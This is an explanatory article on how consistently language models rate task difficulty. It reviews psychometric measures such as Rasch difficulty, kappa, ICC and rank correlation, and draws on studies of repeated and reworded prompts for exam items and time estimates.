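# How consistent are language models' difficulty ratings, and can models grade task difficulty?

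## What does a difficulty rating measure, and how is its consistency tested?

A difficulty rating is a language model's stated judgement of how hard a task is, given as a number, a category or a time. (A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to respond to written instructions, called prompts.) Getting a rating takes seconds, because someone only has to paste the task into a prompt and ask how hard it is. Measuring difficulty directly is much slower, because a few hundred people have to attempt the task before anyone can count the correct answers. Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts*, point out that such pretesting is also expensive and shows the questions to people before the real exam.

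People use difficulty ratings for different purposes. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used a model to review programming exams so that teachers of parallel classes could compare them. *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2025) aims to score the difficulty of problems that neither people nor models can solve yet. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated how long people would have needed for the work in 100,000 conversations, and Anthropic used those estimates to calculate a figure for US productivity growth.

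All of this depends on the model giving roughly the same rating when asked again, and on the rating matching something outside the model. Neither can be checked until it is clear what the rating measures, and prompts often don't specify that.

### One task, several questions

How hard is it to tell whether 12/13 + 7/8 is closest to 1, 2, 19 or 21? Each fraction is a little less than 1, so the answer is 2.

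The obvious way to get a difficulty rating from a model is to ask for a score. In *The “Easy Trap”*, La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues (2026) asked four AI systems to score the difficulty of 32 arithmetic items (single questions or tasks) from 1 to 100, and repeated the request five times per system. For one item, the scores ranged from 6 to 18 and averaged about 13.

A more specific request is to estimate what share of a group would answer the question correctly. For this question, the true figures are known for some groups. In the same study, 38.4% of the 770 Indonesian undergraduates chose the right answer. *Hard Lessons* (Siegler and Lortie-Forgues, 2017) reports that 24% of more than 20,000 American 13- and 14-year-olds did so in 1978, and 27% of a group of 48 did so in 2014. Random guessing among the four options would produce 25%.

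A researcher interested in work rather than school would ask how long the task takes. In its prompt, Anthropic asks for the number of hours "a competent professional would need" and tells the model to assume that this person has the necessary knowledge, background information and tools. For the fraction item, an accurate answer is a few seconds, or about 0.002 hours. A researcher can also ask the model for its own chance of success, which should be very close to 100% on this item for any current frontier model.

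So the same item is a 13 out of 100, a 38% (or a 24%), 0.002 hours and a near-certainty. These measures don't contradict each other, and no formula converts one into another. For example, copying out a phone book takes days but almost anyone can do it, while the fraction item takes seconds and most of the students got it wrong.

A bare score is ambiguous. A 13 could describe how hard an item is for undergraduates, how hard it is for educated adults, or where it falls within the whole of mathematics, and on that last reading it is quite reasonable. La Hadi and colleagues treat the low scores as a mistake. They argue that the models rate how easy an item ought to be, given how early schools teach it, and miss the misconceptions that students carry into university. They may well be right, but a rating can only be wrong about a quantity that somebody has specified, so a usable prompt states a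 population (second-year undergraduates in Indonesia, say) and a unit (percent correct, or hours). Human experts face the same ambiguity. Kolesnikova and colleagues describe two traditions in exam design. In one, experts estimate the proportion of all candidates who will answer correctly. In the other, they picture a borderline candidate who only just deserves to pass, so the same expert should give different numbers under the two methods.

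It also matters who produces the measure and how. Ballon and colleagues sort existing measures of difficulty along those lines, which gives four kinds:

| | From judgement | From performance |
|---|---|---|
| People | a teacher labels a problem "hard" | the share of students who solve it |
| Language models | a difficulty rating | a pass rate: the share of a model's attempts that succeed |

(Their own method also rests on model judgement, except that the model repeatedly picks the harder of two problems and a formula turns the wins into scores.)

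The two model cells are easy to confuse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, separate them by treating the model as an observer or as an actor. The observer sees a question and its correct answer, and predicts how hard students will find it. The actor answers the question without seeing the correct answer. Yan and colleagues make a similar distinction for programming exams. Their reviewing model read the problem and a reference solution, rated aspects such as conceptual and debugging difficulty, and wrote no code. In a separate experiment, ten models wrote programs, submitted them to an automatic judge and revised them after feedback.

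How much the four kinds of difficulty differ in practice varies a good deal. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, the problems that more of the ten models solved were mostly the ones that more of the 120 students solved. The rank correlation was 0.87 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), though this figure is not very precise because it comes from only eight problems. On competition mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of only about 0.34 between difficulty as people rate it and difficulty as computed from models' answers. *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning* falls somewhere between. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also did worse on the questions that people found harder, solving all 20 of the easiest and 13 of the 20 hardest. A rating that tracks one kind of difficulty well may therefore be a poor guide to another, so a study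 that reports "agreement with difficulty" has to say which kind it used.

### Difficulty computed from answers

Researchers calculate empirical difficulty from how test-takers performed. The simplest measure is the proportion who answered correctly, which was 0.384 for the fraction item among the Indonesian undergraduates. A high proportion means an easy item, so researchers often subtract it from 1 to get a number that rises with difficulty.

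The trouble with this number is that it mixes the item with the group. The fraction item has a proportion correct of 0.384 in one population and 0.24 in another, and nothing in either figure separates a hard item from a weak class. Item response theory, the standard statistical framework in testing, tries to separate them. Its simplest form is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

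An item's difficulty is the ability level at which a person has a 50% chance of solving it, so difficulty and ability are measured on the same scale. *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test* gives the example of a verbal item that people 1.5 standard deviations above average ability solve half the time.

Under the Rasch model, a student with ability 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item with difficulty 1. A student with ability 0 has a chance of 1/(1 + e), or 26.9%, and a student with ability 2 has a 73.1% chance. If half of a class has ability 0 and half has ability 1, the expected proportion correct is the average of 0.269 and 0.5, which is 0.384 and happens to match the Indonesian figure. If everyone has ability 0, the expected proportion is 0.269, even though the item's difficulty is still 1. Kolesnikova and colleagues did the same kind of conversion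 after fitting Rasch models to schoolchildren's answers on an online mathematics platform, turning the resulting difficulties into expected proportions correct.

The separation depends on how well the Rasch model fits the data. If it fits, every group finds the items hard in the same order, and a weaker group does worse on all of them. Real groups sometimes deviate from this pattern. Psychometricians check for this with a test called differential item functioning, which looks for items that one group finds harder than another group of equal overall ability does. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies the test to human learners and six chatbots on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam, to find questions that are disproportionately hard for one of the two groups. The Rasch model also does not account for guessing. It predicts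 that very weak students have almost no chance of success, but on four-option questions they will still get about a quarter right by guessing, which is roughly how the American teenagers scored.

La Hadi and colleagues used a model that also estimates how sharply each item separates strong students from weak ones. With that extra parameter, the fitted difficulties can rank items differently from the proportions of correct answers. Their students got 100 ÷ ½ right 34.2% of the time and the fraction sum 38.4% of the time, so the division is harder by proportion correct, but the sum has the higher fitted difficulty (0.84 against 0.67). Over all 32 items, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. The choice of measure therefore affects how accurate a model's difficulty ratings appear. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the fitted difficulties and 0.78 with the proportions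 correct, although both measures came from the same students' answers.

Researchers can fit the same statistical models to language models' answers, treating each language model as one examinee, but the supply of examinees is then a problem. When *RIDE* fitted difficulties using 11 models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, the correlation with human-rated difficulty dropped from 0.34 to 0.28, which the paper attributes to bias from the small group.

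Preparation also affects how difficult students find a problem. Yan and colleagues distinguish the intrinsic difficulty of a programming problem, which comes from its concepts and implementation, from its effective difficulty in a given exam, which also depends on how much time students had and whether they had met the problem in a practice bank. Their reviewing model saw only the problem and a reference solution, so a large gap between its rating and the students' results might mean that the rating was wrong or that many students had already practised the problem.

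### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or reworded measurements of the same items agree. Validity is how closely a rating matches what its user wants to measure. A highly reliable rating is not necessarily valid, but poor reliability limits validity because a rating that changes a lot from one measurement to the next cannot closely match anything else.

Exam marking, a related task for language models, shows that scores can be consistent but inaccurate. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI system marked the same 15 handwritten papers twice. The two sets of totals correlated at 0.96 and differed by 0.78 marks on average. The first run's totals differed from the human marker's by 1.45 marks on average and were 1.18 marks too high overall. The second run had the same upward bias, so repeated marking alone would not have revealed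 it. Difficulty ratings can have the same problem. ChatGPT rated the fraction item's difficulty between 6 and 9 out of 100 in all five runs, although six in ten students got it wrong.

Researchers use psychology's names for the different kinds of reliability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) defines test-retest reliability for a language model as consistency across independent runs with the same prompt and settings, and parallel-forms reliability as consistency across differently worded prompts with the same meaning. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, adds agreement among raters, which here means different models.

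Most models have a "temperature" setting that controls how randomly they choose words, but the psychology workflow warns against relying on a temperature of zero to make ratings repeatable. Tiny differences in numerical calculation can still change an answer, and companies sometimes update a model without announcing it. The workflow suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, or sampling until the average is known to within, say, 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

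Anthropic tested the reliability and validity of a model's time estimates separately. To test reliability, it reworded the prompt and compared the answers over 1,800 conversations. Testing validity requires outside evidence, so it compared the model's estimates with the hours developers had tracked for 1,000 software tasks.

A difficulty rating can also be valid for one use but not another. Yan and colleagues take this idea from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two theorists of educational testing who argued that what needs validating is an interpretation of a score, not the score itself. In Yan and colleagues' data from an introductory programming course, the model's ratings of 106 problems had a rank correlation of −0.55 with the proportion of students who passed each one (negative because fewer students pass harder problems). When the data were averaged by exam, the relation across the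 16 exams was close to zero. The paper's explanation is that the mix of students in a given year mattered more than the problems did. A teacher could reasonably use those ratings to find the harder problems, but not to decide which year had the harder exam.

### What should move a rating and what should not

A consistency test requires deciding first which changes should not affect the model's judgement. Three are uncontroversial. The rating should stay the same when the prompt is repeated or replaced with a prompt variant, which is a rewording of the instruction intended to request the same judgement. A linear change of scale should change only the number, so that a 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 becomes a 70 on a scale from 0 to 100.

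To compare ratings across scales, a researcher first maps them all onto one range. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) maps every score onto the interval from 0 to 1, though it studies models that judge things like text quality and toxicity rather than difficulty. The mapping depends on the scale's end points. A 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 maps to 0.70, but a 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 maps to (7 − 1)/9, or 0.67. The number of steps also matters, because ten distinct grades can't fit on a five-point scale unless some are merged. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore allowed fractional scores on every scale, so that only the numerical range differed.

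Other changes should affect the rating. If the task becomes harder, its difficulty rating should rise. If the population changes from undergraduates to 13-year-olds, the expected proportion correct should fall. A test that only counts how rarely ratings change would wrongly reward a model that returned 38% for both groups.

It can be hard to tell a rewording from a new question. One of Anthropic's variants describes the worker as an "employee with appropriate skills" and another as a "skilled professional". The company treats these as the same question, which seems fair for its purposes. But someone could reasonably think that a skilled professional works faster than an employee who merely has the appropriate skills, and then part of any difference between the answers would come from the model reading the prompt correctly. When a study reports that rewording changed the ratings, it is worth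 checking whether the wordings mean the same thing.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose a model rates five tasks from 1 to 10 under three wordings of the same instruction. The numbers are invented.

| Task | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Wording 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Wording 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Every rating from wording 2 is two points higher than the rating from wording 1. Ratings from wording 3 differ from those of wording 1 by one point, higher for some tasks and lower for others. How well do the wordings agree?

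The crudest measure is the flip rate, the proportion of items whose rating differs between runs. La Hadi and colleagues use it for repeated runs, and it works equally well for comparing wordings. Here it is 100% for both comparisons because every task's rating changes. The flip rate counts small and large changes equally, so it tends to be higher on a fine scale than on a coarse one. A model that rates every task 5 has a flip rate of zero, even though its ratings don't show the user which tasks are harder.

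Kappa starts from exact agreement too, then subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Wordings 1 and 2 never give a task the same rating, so their observed agreement is 0. Only the ratings 4 and 7 occur under both wordings, and each wording gives each of them to one task in five, so the chance agreement is 2 × (1/5 × 1/5) = 0.08. Kappa is then −0.08/0.92, or about −0.09, slightly worse than chance. Basic kappa treats a 7 against an 8 as being as bad as a 1 against a 10, so it is a better fit for true categories. If the user only wants to know whether a task scores 6 or more, wordings 1 and 2 agree on three tasks out of five, and kappa rises to 0.29.

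Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one set of ratings is plotted against the other. Adding a constant to every rating in a set, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change r. Spearman's rank correlation, rho, first replaces the ratings with their ranks, so it depends only on their order. Li, Chen and colleagues chose rho for this reason, and because it lets them treat exam data with continuous difficulty values the same way as data with only "easy", "medium" and "hard" labels. Both correlations are exactly 1 between wordings 1 and 2.

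When difficulty is measured in time, researchers often compute Pearson's correlation using the logarithms of the times, and write it as r_log. Task lengths can range from minutes to weeks, so a few very long tasks would dominate a correlation computed on the raw hours. On a log scale, mistaking one hour for two counts the same as mistaking ten hours for twenty.

So for one pair of wordings there is a perfect correlation alongside a kappa below zero. The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, was designed for this situation. It comes in several forms, and the absolute-agreement form counts a shift as disagreement. The idea is to treat each rating as a sum of an overall average, an amount for the task, an amount for the wording, and a remainder. With n tasks and k wordings the formula, as Li, Zhao and colleagues give it, is:

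ICC(A,1) = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1)·MS_E + (k/n)·(MS_R − MS_E))

MS_I is k times the variance of the task averages, MS_R is n times the variance of the wording averages, and MS_E is the mean square of what remains after removing the task and wording effects.

For wordings 1 and 2, the task averages are 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. Their variance is 5.7, so MS_I is 11.4. The wording averages are 5.2 and 7.2, with a variance of 2, so MS_R is 10. The gap between the wordings is always exactly 2, so there is no residual variation and MS_E is 0. That gives 11.4/(11.4 + 0.4 × 10) = 0.74. Dividing the task variance by the total variance, 5.7/(5.7 + 2), also gives 0.74, so the wording of the instruction accounts for about a quarter of the variation in these ratings.

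| Measure | Wordings 1 and 2 (constant shift) | Wordings 1 and 3 (scattered changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 100% | 100% |
| Kappa | −0.09 | 0 |
| Pearson's r | 1 | 0.90 |
| Spearman's rho | 1 | 0.95 |
| ICC(A,1) | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Wording 2 agrees better with wording 1 when measured by correlation, but wording 3 agrees better when measured by ICC. Both results are correct because wording 2 keeps the tasks in exactly the same order but shifts the overall level of the ratings, while wording 3 changes the order slightly and keeps the level about the same. Readers can't tell from a single coefficient in a paper's abstract whether the order or the level changed.

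The ICC also has a weakness, because it depends on the tasks as well as the rater. If a model rates five tasks of more similar difficulty 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and then rates each one two points higher, the ICC falls from 0.74 to 0.26. The shift is the same as before, but the ratings vary less between tasks. Correlations also depend on the variation between tasks once the ratings contain some random error. A benchmark that mixes primary-school sums with research mathematics will therefore make almost any rater look reliable. Small samples also make these estimates imprecise. In the exam-marking study, the ICC between two runs on a drawing question was 0.52, but with 15 papers the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.80, which is too wide to show much about consistency.

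Another version, ICC(A,k), measures the reliability of an average over k ratings. For wordings 1 and 2 it is 11.4/13.4, or 0.85. Ratings look more consistent when a paper reports this version instead of the reliability of a single rating, so it helps to check which one is reported.

### Order and values

Some uses of difficulty ratings depend only on the order. A developer ordering training examples from easy to hard gets the same sequence from wording 1 or wording 2, and a developer picking out the hardest tenth of a benchmark gets the same tasks. For these uses, rank correlation is the right measure, and a constant shift in the ratings doesn't matter.

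That holds only while all the ratings come from the same model and the same prompt wording. Suppose a team rates task B under wording 2 and task C under wording 1, perhaps because someone edited the prompt partway through the project. B gets a 6 and C gets a 5, which is the wrong order, even though each wording on its own ranks the tasks correctly. Merging datasets rated by different models carries the same risk.

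Other uses, including any with a cut-off, need the values themselves. *Education Research*, a comparison of three AI systems with master's students specialising in multiple sclerosis, calls a question easy if at least 80% of students answered it correctly, medium from 50% to 79%, and hard below that. Those labels came from real students' answers. To produce the same labels, a model would need to estimate the percentages about right, because a shift of ten points would move questions from one group to another. In the invented example, if tasks rated 6 or more count as hard, there are two hard tasks under wording 1 and four under wording 2.

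When scores are judged against a cut-off, small changes matter only for items near it. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) graded 435 exam scripts four times each. Only 23 scripts passed in some runs and failed in others, and their average score was 19.88, just below the pass mark of 20. A cut-off can therefore tolerate more unreliability when fewer items score close to it.

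Ratings that order questions about equally well can differ in how accurate their values are, in real data as well as invented examples. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) tried eight prompts on questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Under two of them, GPT-4o's ratings had almost the same rank correlation with the exam's own difficulty values, 0.33 and 0.31. The prompt with the slightly higher correlation had a much larger typical error (root mean squared error), 3.50 compared with 2.25, so someone choosing between the two by rank correlation would have picked the less accurate one. Kolesnikova and colleagues mention a similar result from a 1952 study, in which human judges ordered test items well but their estimates of the percentage passing were significantly off.

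Productivity estimates are the most demanding case because they use the values in arithmetic. Anthropic measures the gain on a task as the natural logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with it. A task with roughly the average figures in its report would take 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it, an 80% saving, so the measured gain would be ln(90/18), or 1.61. If the person would have needed only 45 minutes without AI, the true saving is 60% and the true gain is 0.92, so the measured gain was about 75% too large. If the model had doubled the time without AI for every task, both r_log and the rank correlation with the true times would still be perfect.

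Compression causes a similar problem. Compressed ratings spread less than the true values, so easy items are rated too hard and hard items too easy. For example, if five tasks really take 0.25, 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours and a model estimates 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, rho and r_log are both 1, but the model's total is 15.5 hours and the true total is a little over 85.

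## How much do ratings change when a prompt is repeated or reworded?

### Why the same prompt can give different ratings

A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits). At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token. The software turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z / T), where T is the temperature setting, so a lower temperature makes the most likely token even more likely.

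When rating an item from 1 to 10 at a temperature of 1, a model might have a 50% chance of answering 6, a 40% chance of answering 7 and a 10% chance of answering 5. Two runs would then disagree 58% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, the chances become about 75% for a 6 and 25% for a 7, and two runs still disagree 37% of the time. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer should be 6 every time.

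In practice, a model's output can still change when a prompt is repeated at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, which a researcher can neither see nor control. When Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different completions.

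A rating is only a token or two, so rounding should matter less than it does for a long answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that tiny rounding differences can change the chosen token when the top two scores are close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation and found it negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. In the example, the probabilities of the 6 and the 7 both fall in that range. The risk is probably greater when a prompt asks for reasoning first, as Anthropic's does, because any word of the reasoning can change, and the rating depends on the reasoning. Some models also don't let users set the temperature.

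### Repeated difficulty ratings

In the arithmetic study by La Hadi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gave inconsistent ratings to 10 of the 11 fraction items across five runs, a flip rate of almost 91%.

Many of those flips were small, though. The paper lists the lowest and highest rating from each system for five of the fraction items, the ones that the systems underestimated most compared with the students' results:

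| Item | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | ChatGPT 5.2 | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ÷ ½ | 13–18 | 10–15 | 8–18 | 6–12 |
| 12/13 + 7/8 (estimate) | 10–18 | 12–16 | 6–9 | 10–16 |
| 2 3/5 + 1 2/3 | 17–20 | 18–25 | 10–18 | 12–18 |
| 2/3 − 3/5 | 10–16 | 15–18 | 9–16 | 9–18 |
| 12/15 ÷ 4/15 | 14–16 | 12–14 | 9–22 | 8–13 |
| Average width of range | 4.8 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

Gemini has the narrowest ranges of the four systems on these items, despite its flip rate, which ignores the size of a change. Its ratings of any one item span 2 to 7 points on a 100-point scale, while ChatGPT's ranges are about twice as wide on average. If a teacher counted every rating below 30 as "easy", all 100 ratings behind this table would get the same label, and the flip rate would be zero.

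A change of four or five points matters when items have similar ratings. Averaged over all systems and runs, the ratings of these five items range only from 12.3 to 17.1, so ratings differ about as much between runs as between items. A single run therefore can't rank the five items reliably. ChatGPT's rating of the last item was at one point higher than any rating it gave the other four, and at another point close to the bottom. These changes probably don't matter to someone who only wants to separate fraction sums from university calculus.

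Most of the systems flipped their ratings more often on the fraction items than on the full set. La Hadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are less certain about problems that trigger misconceptions. That may be right, but ratings of easier items could also flip less because they are already close to 1 and have less room to move. They also found that how much a model's ratings varied did not consistently predict how wrong the ratings were.

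Repeat tests of other kinds of judgement also find frequent changes:

- In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models chose the better of two responses at a temperature of 1. About 14% of their verdicts changed on a repeat, and for one reasoning question the figure reached 56%.
- In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen 3 was the most reliable judge on a set of conversations, and it still gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.
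- In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, 49% of the exam scripts got exactly the same total out of 40 in all four runs.
- In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025), which had models score students' work, most models had an ICC between repeated runs of about 0.76 to 0.87.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because a score out of 40 can change in more ways than a choice between two responses, and four runs give more chances for a change than two. The exam-marking result does resemble Gemini's, in that about half of the totals changed at least once but every run's totals correlated at 0.96 or higher with the human graders' totals.

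Repeating one prompt also doesn't show how much the ratings depend on its wording. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of how appropriately language learners express themselves. Consistency between runs of a single prompt on a single model was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.74 when the calculation also counted differences between prompts and between models as error.

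### Rewording a request for hours

The most direct test of rewording a difficulty prompt is Anthropic's November 2025 productivity study. Versions of its prompt asked about an "employee with appropriate skills", a "skilled professional", and a "human worker" who is "competent in the relevant field". Anthropic ran each version on 1,800 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The r_log between versions ranged from 0.89 to 0.93, and was lowest between the "employee" and "human worker" versions.

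That is high agreement, but single estimates can still change noticeably. If the log times under each wording have a standard deviation of s, the difference between them has a standard deviation of s × √(2(1 − r)). Anthropic doesn't report s, but if about two-thirds of the tasks are within a factor of three of the typical length, an r_log of 0.89 means that changing the wording typically multiplies or divides an estimate by about 1.7. An r_log of 0.93 means a factor of about 1.5. A task estimated at an hour under one wording could easily be estimated at 40 minutes or an hour and a half under another.

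The published result does not measure whether rewording the prompt raises or lowers the estimates overall. If one wording made every estimate 30% longer than another, r_log would not reflect the difference, but the measured productivity gain on each task would rise by ln(1.3), or 0.26. This is a sizeable change, since the gain on a typical task is about 1.6.

There is also no figure for the same wording run twice. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 0.89 and a perfect 1 comes from the wording and how much would have appeared anyway. If two runs of the same prompt also had an r_log of 0.92, the rewording would have cost almost nothing. (The agreement between wordings is in any case much closer than the model's agreement with developers' tracked hours, where r_log was 0.46.)

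### Eight prompts for Brazilian exam questions

*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* changed a good deal more than a phrase. It gave eight prompt templates to ten models, which rated 1,031 questions from the Brazilian exam (ENEM) on a scale from 1 to 10. (Claude Sonnet 4 got only four of them, to save money.)

The simplest template is a request for a rating from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). A second specifies that the rating is for the average student taking ENEM and that 1 means almost all students answer correctly. Others include two example questions rated 9 and 2, an instruction to act as an education specialist, or an instruction to solve the question before rating it. In another, the model imagines three examiners sharing their assessments. The most elaborate template is a scoring sheet. The model estimates the percentage of students who will answer correctly, converts it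 to an initial score, then adds as many as two points each for complex language, many steps, abstract concepts and unusual questions.

These templates differ in content as well as wording, and only some of them define difficulty. The results therefore probably overstate how much ratings change when a prompt is reworded but keeps the same meaning.

The study calculated the standard deviation of each model's ratings for an item across the templates, then took the median over all items. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest median, at 0.58 points, though with only four of the eight templates. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 0.64 with all eight. Most of the other models were between 1.0 and 1.4, and GPT-4o was highest at 1.60.

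For GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral Large, changing the template typically moved a question's rating by more than the questions differ from one another in true difficulty. The true difficulties, taken from the exam's own statistics and converted to the same 1-to-10 scale, have a standard deviation of only 1.19. The templates that ask for long reasoning increased the spread of the ratings by 20 to 40%, and only the scoring sheet produced many ratings of 9 or 10. That isn't surprising, since the sheet can add eight points to the initial score and can't subtract any.

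The order of the questions changed too. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's ratings and the exam's difficulty values under three of the simpler templates:

| Model | Bare instruction | Students and scale defined | Two rated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Mistral Large | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
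| Qwen-3 14B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

A short statement of who the students are and what the numbers mean improved the order for all seven models, though only trivially for Llama. This fits the idea that a bare request for a score is ambiguous, and that some of the variation between prompts comes from models interpreting the request differently. The two examples, one easy question and one hard, made the order worse for five models and better for two. With only two examples, a different pair might have had a different effect.

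The order of ratings can also change a lot even when the ratings themselves change little. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings changed least between templates, but their rank correlation with the exam's values ranged from 0.05, when the model had to reason step by step, to 0.33, when the prompt defined the students and the scale. When many questions have similar ratings, a change of half a point is enough to reorder them.

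### Paraphrased instructions for judging quality

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of true paraphrases, but its models judged the quality of text rather than difficulty. For example, they judged whether a reply in a conversation was interesting, whether an answer was correct, or how good a response was overall on a scale from 1 to 10. The study covered 12 datasets and five models from several companies, with five wordings of every instruction.

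Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, wrote four paraphrases of each original instruction. People then checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, and another model checked the syntax. A standard program for comparing the meaning of sentences gave the wordings an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, even though they shared relatively few words. Three annotators also rated how closely the tasks requested by each pair of wordings matched, giving an average of 76 out of 100.

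The wordings were close in meaning but, at 76 out of 100, not identical. One original uses the word "understandable" to describe a response, and its paraphrase uses "clear and easy to comprehend". Someone could reasonably find a dense paragraph understandable but not easy to comprehend. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the longer phrase may be a stricter standard. Some of the disagreement they found may therefore come from correct answers to slightly different questions.

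To measure agreement they used Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two sets of ratings. They first needed to know how well a model agrees with itself when nothing changes, so they ran fixed prompts five times at a temperature very close to zero. Kappa was 0.89. Across the paraphrases, at the same temperature, it averaged about 0.40. (In places the paper gives 0.24 for the same drop, without explaining the difference. The 0.40 is the average in its breakdown by model and type of judgement.)

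Kappa varied more by type of judgement than by model. The five models' averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.47, while kappa was 0.69 for whether the supplied evidence supports an answer, 0.47 for whether an answer is correct, and 0.26 for the general quality of a conversation. Judgements with a concrete criterion seem to change less when the prompt is reworded. If that carries over to difficulty, asking what percentage of second-year students will answer correctly should give more consistent ratings than asking for a score out of 10, but this study isn't enough to confirm that.

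Prompts that were closer in meaning did not produce ratings that agreed noticeably better. The correlation between similarity and agreement was −0.11 and not statistically significant, so a developer can't assume that a small edit to the prompt will leave the ratings unchanged.

Subasic and colleagues repeated the fixed-prompt test at a temperature of 0.7, an ordinary setting for a chatbot, and kappa fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Ratings from identical prompts at this setting agreed about as poorly as ratings from paraphrased prompts did at a temperature near zero. If a study rewords a prompt at an ordinary temperature and finds low agreement, much of the disagreement might come from the temperature rather than the rewording.

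People also react to the wording of instructions, so for comparison ten professional annotators judged 650 examples using the same paraphrases. Their kappa was 0.80, twice the models' average, even though it includes disagreement between different people, which should have lowered it. In an earlier study that the paper cites, paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement among human annotators only from 0.81 to 0.72. However, the human results were, according to the paper, normalised to a range from 0 to 1, and the paper gives no formula. If this means rescaling a kappa that can go down to −1, the original value would be 0.60 and the gap between people and models would be about half as large.

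### How 0.9 and 0.4 can both be right

Time estimates from Anthropic's different wordings agreed at around 0.9, and quality judgements from Subasic and colleagues' wordings agreed at around 0.4. These figures do not show that time estimates are more than twice as consistent as quality judgements.

One study asked for the length of a task, which has a fairly definite meaning and which the model can work out from the steps involved. The other asked whether a conversation was interesting. That is a matter of taste, and a slight change of emphasis can change the answer from yes to no.

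They also used different statistics. Kappa gives no credit for near misses, which barely affect a correlation. Exact agreement is also an unsuitable standard for time estimates, because few people would mind if a model said 1.5 hours once and 1.6 hours the next time.

Prompt Lottery found that switching from the default wording to the best paraphrase changed the correlation with human ratings by at most 0.02 on the three datasets with public human ratings, although individual scores often differed. It also used the judges to rank four models. The judge of overall response quality had an average kappa of 0.28, but on one set of everyday conversations it ranked the models identically under all five wordings. The judge of factual correctness had one of the highest kappas in the study on a set of reading questions, but the models' positions there changed in 43% of the comparisons between wordings.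 This is probably because the four models were about equally good at those questions, so a few changed scores were enough to reorder them.

The third difference is the range of the items, which raises the correlation. Anthropic's average time estimates run from about 0.3 hours for some manual occupations to 2 hours for management, and individual conversations vary more than these averages. The variance of the log times is the sum of V, which comes from real differences between tasks, and E, which comes from wording and chance. If the effects of wording and chance are independent for each wording, the correlation between two wordings is V / (V + E), so at a correlation of 0.90, E is one-ninth of V.

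If the task lengths in the same test were only half as spread out on the log scale, V would fall to a quarter of its old value and E would stay the same. The correlation would then be 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.11), or 0.69, even though the model would be exactly as sensitive to wording as before. A researcher who plans to rate tasks of similar length, such as a set of bug fixes that each take an hour or two, should therefore expect less agreement between wordings than Anthropic found.

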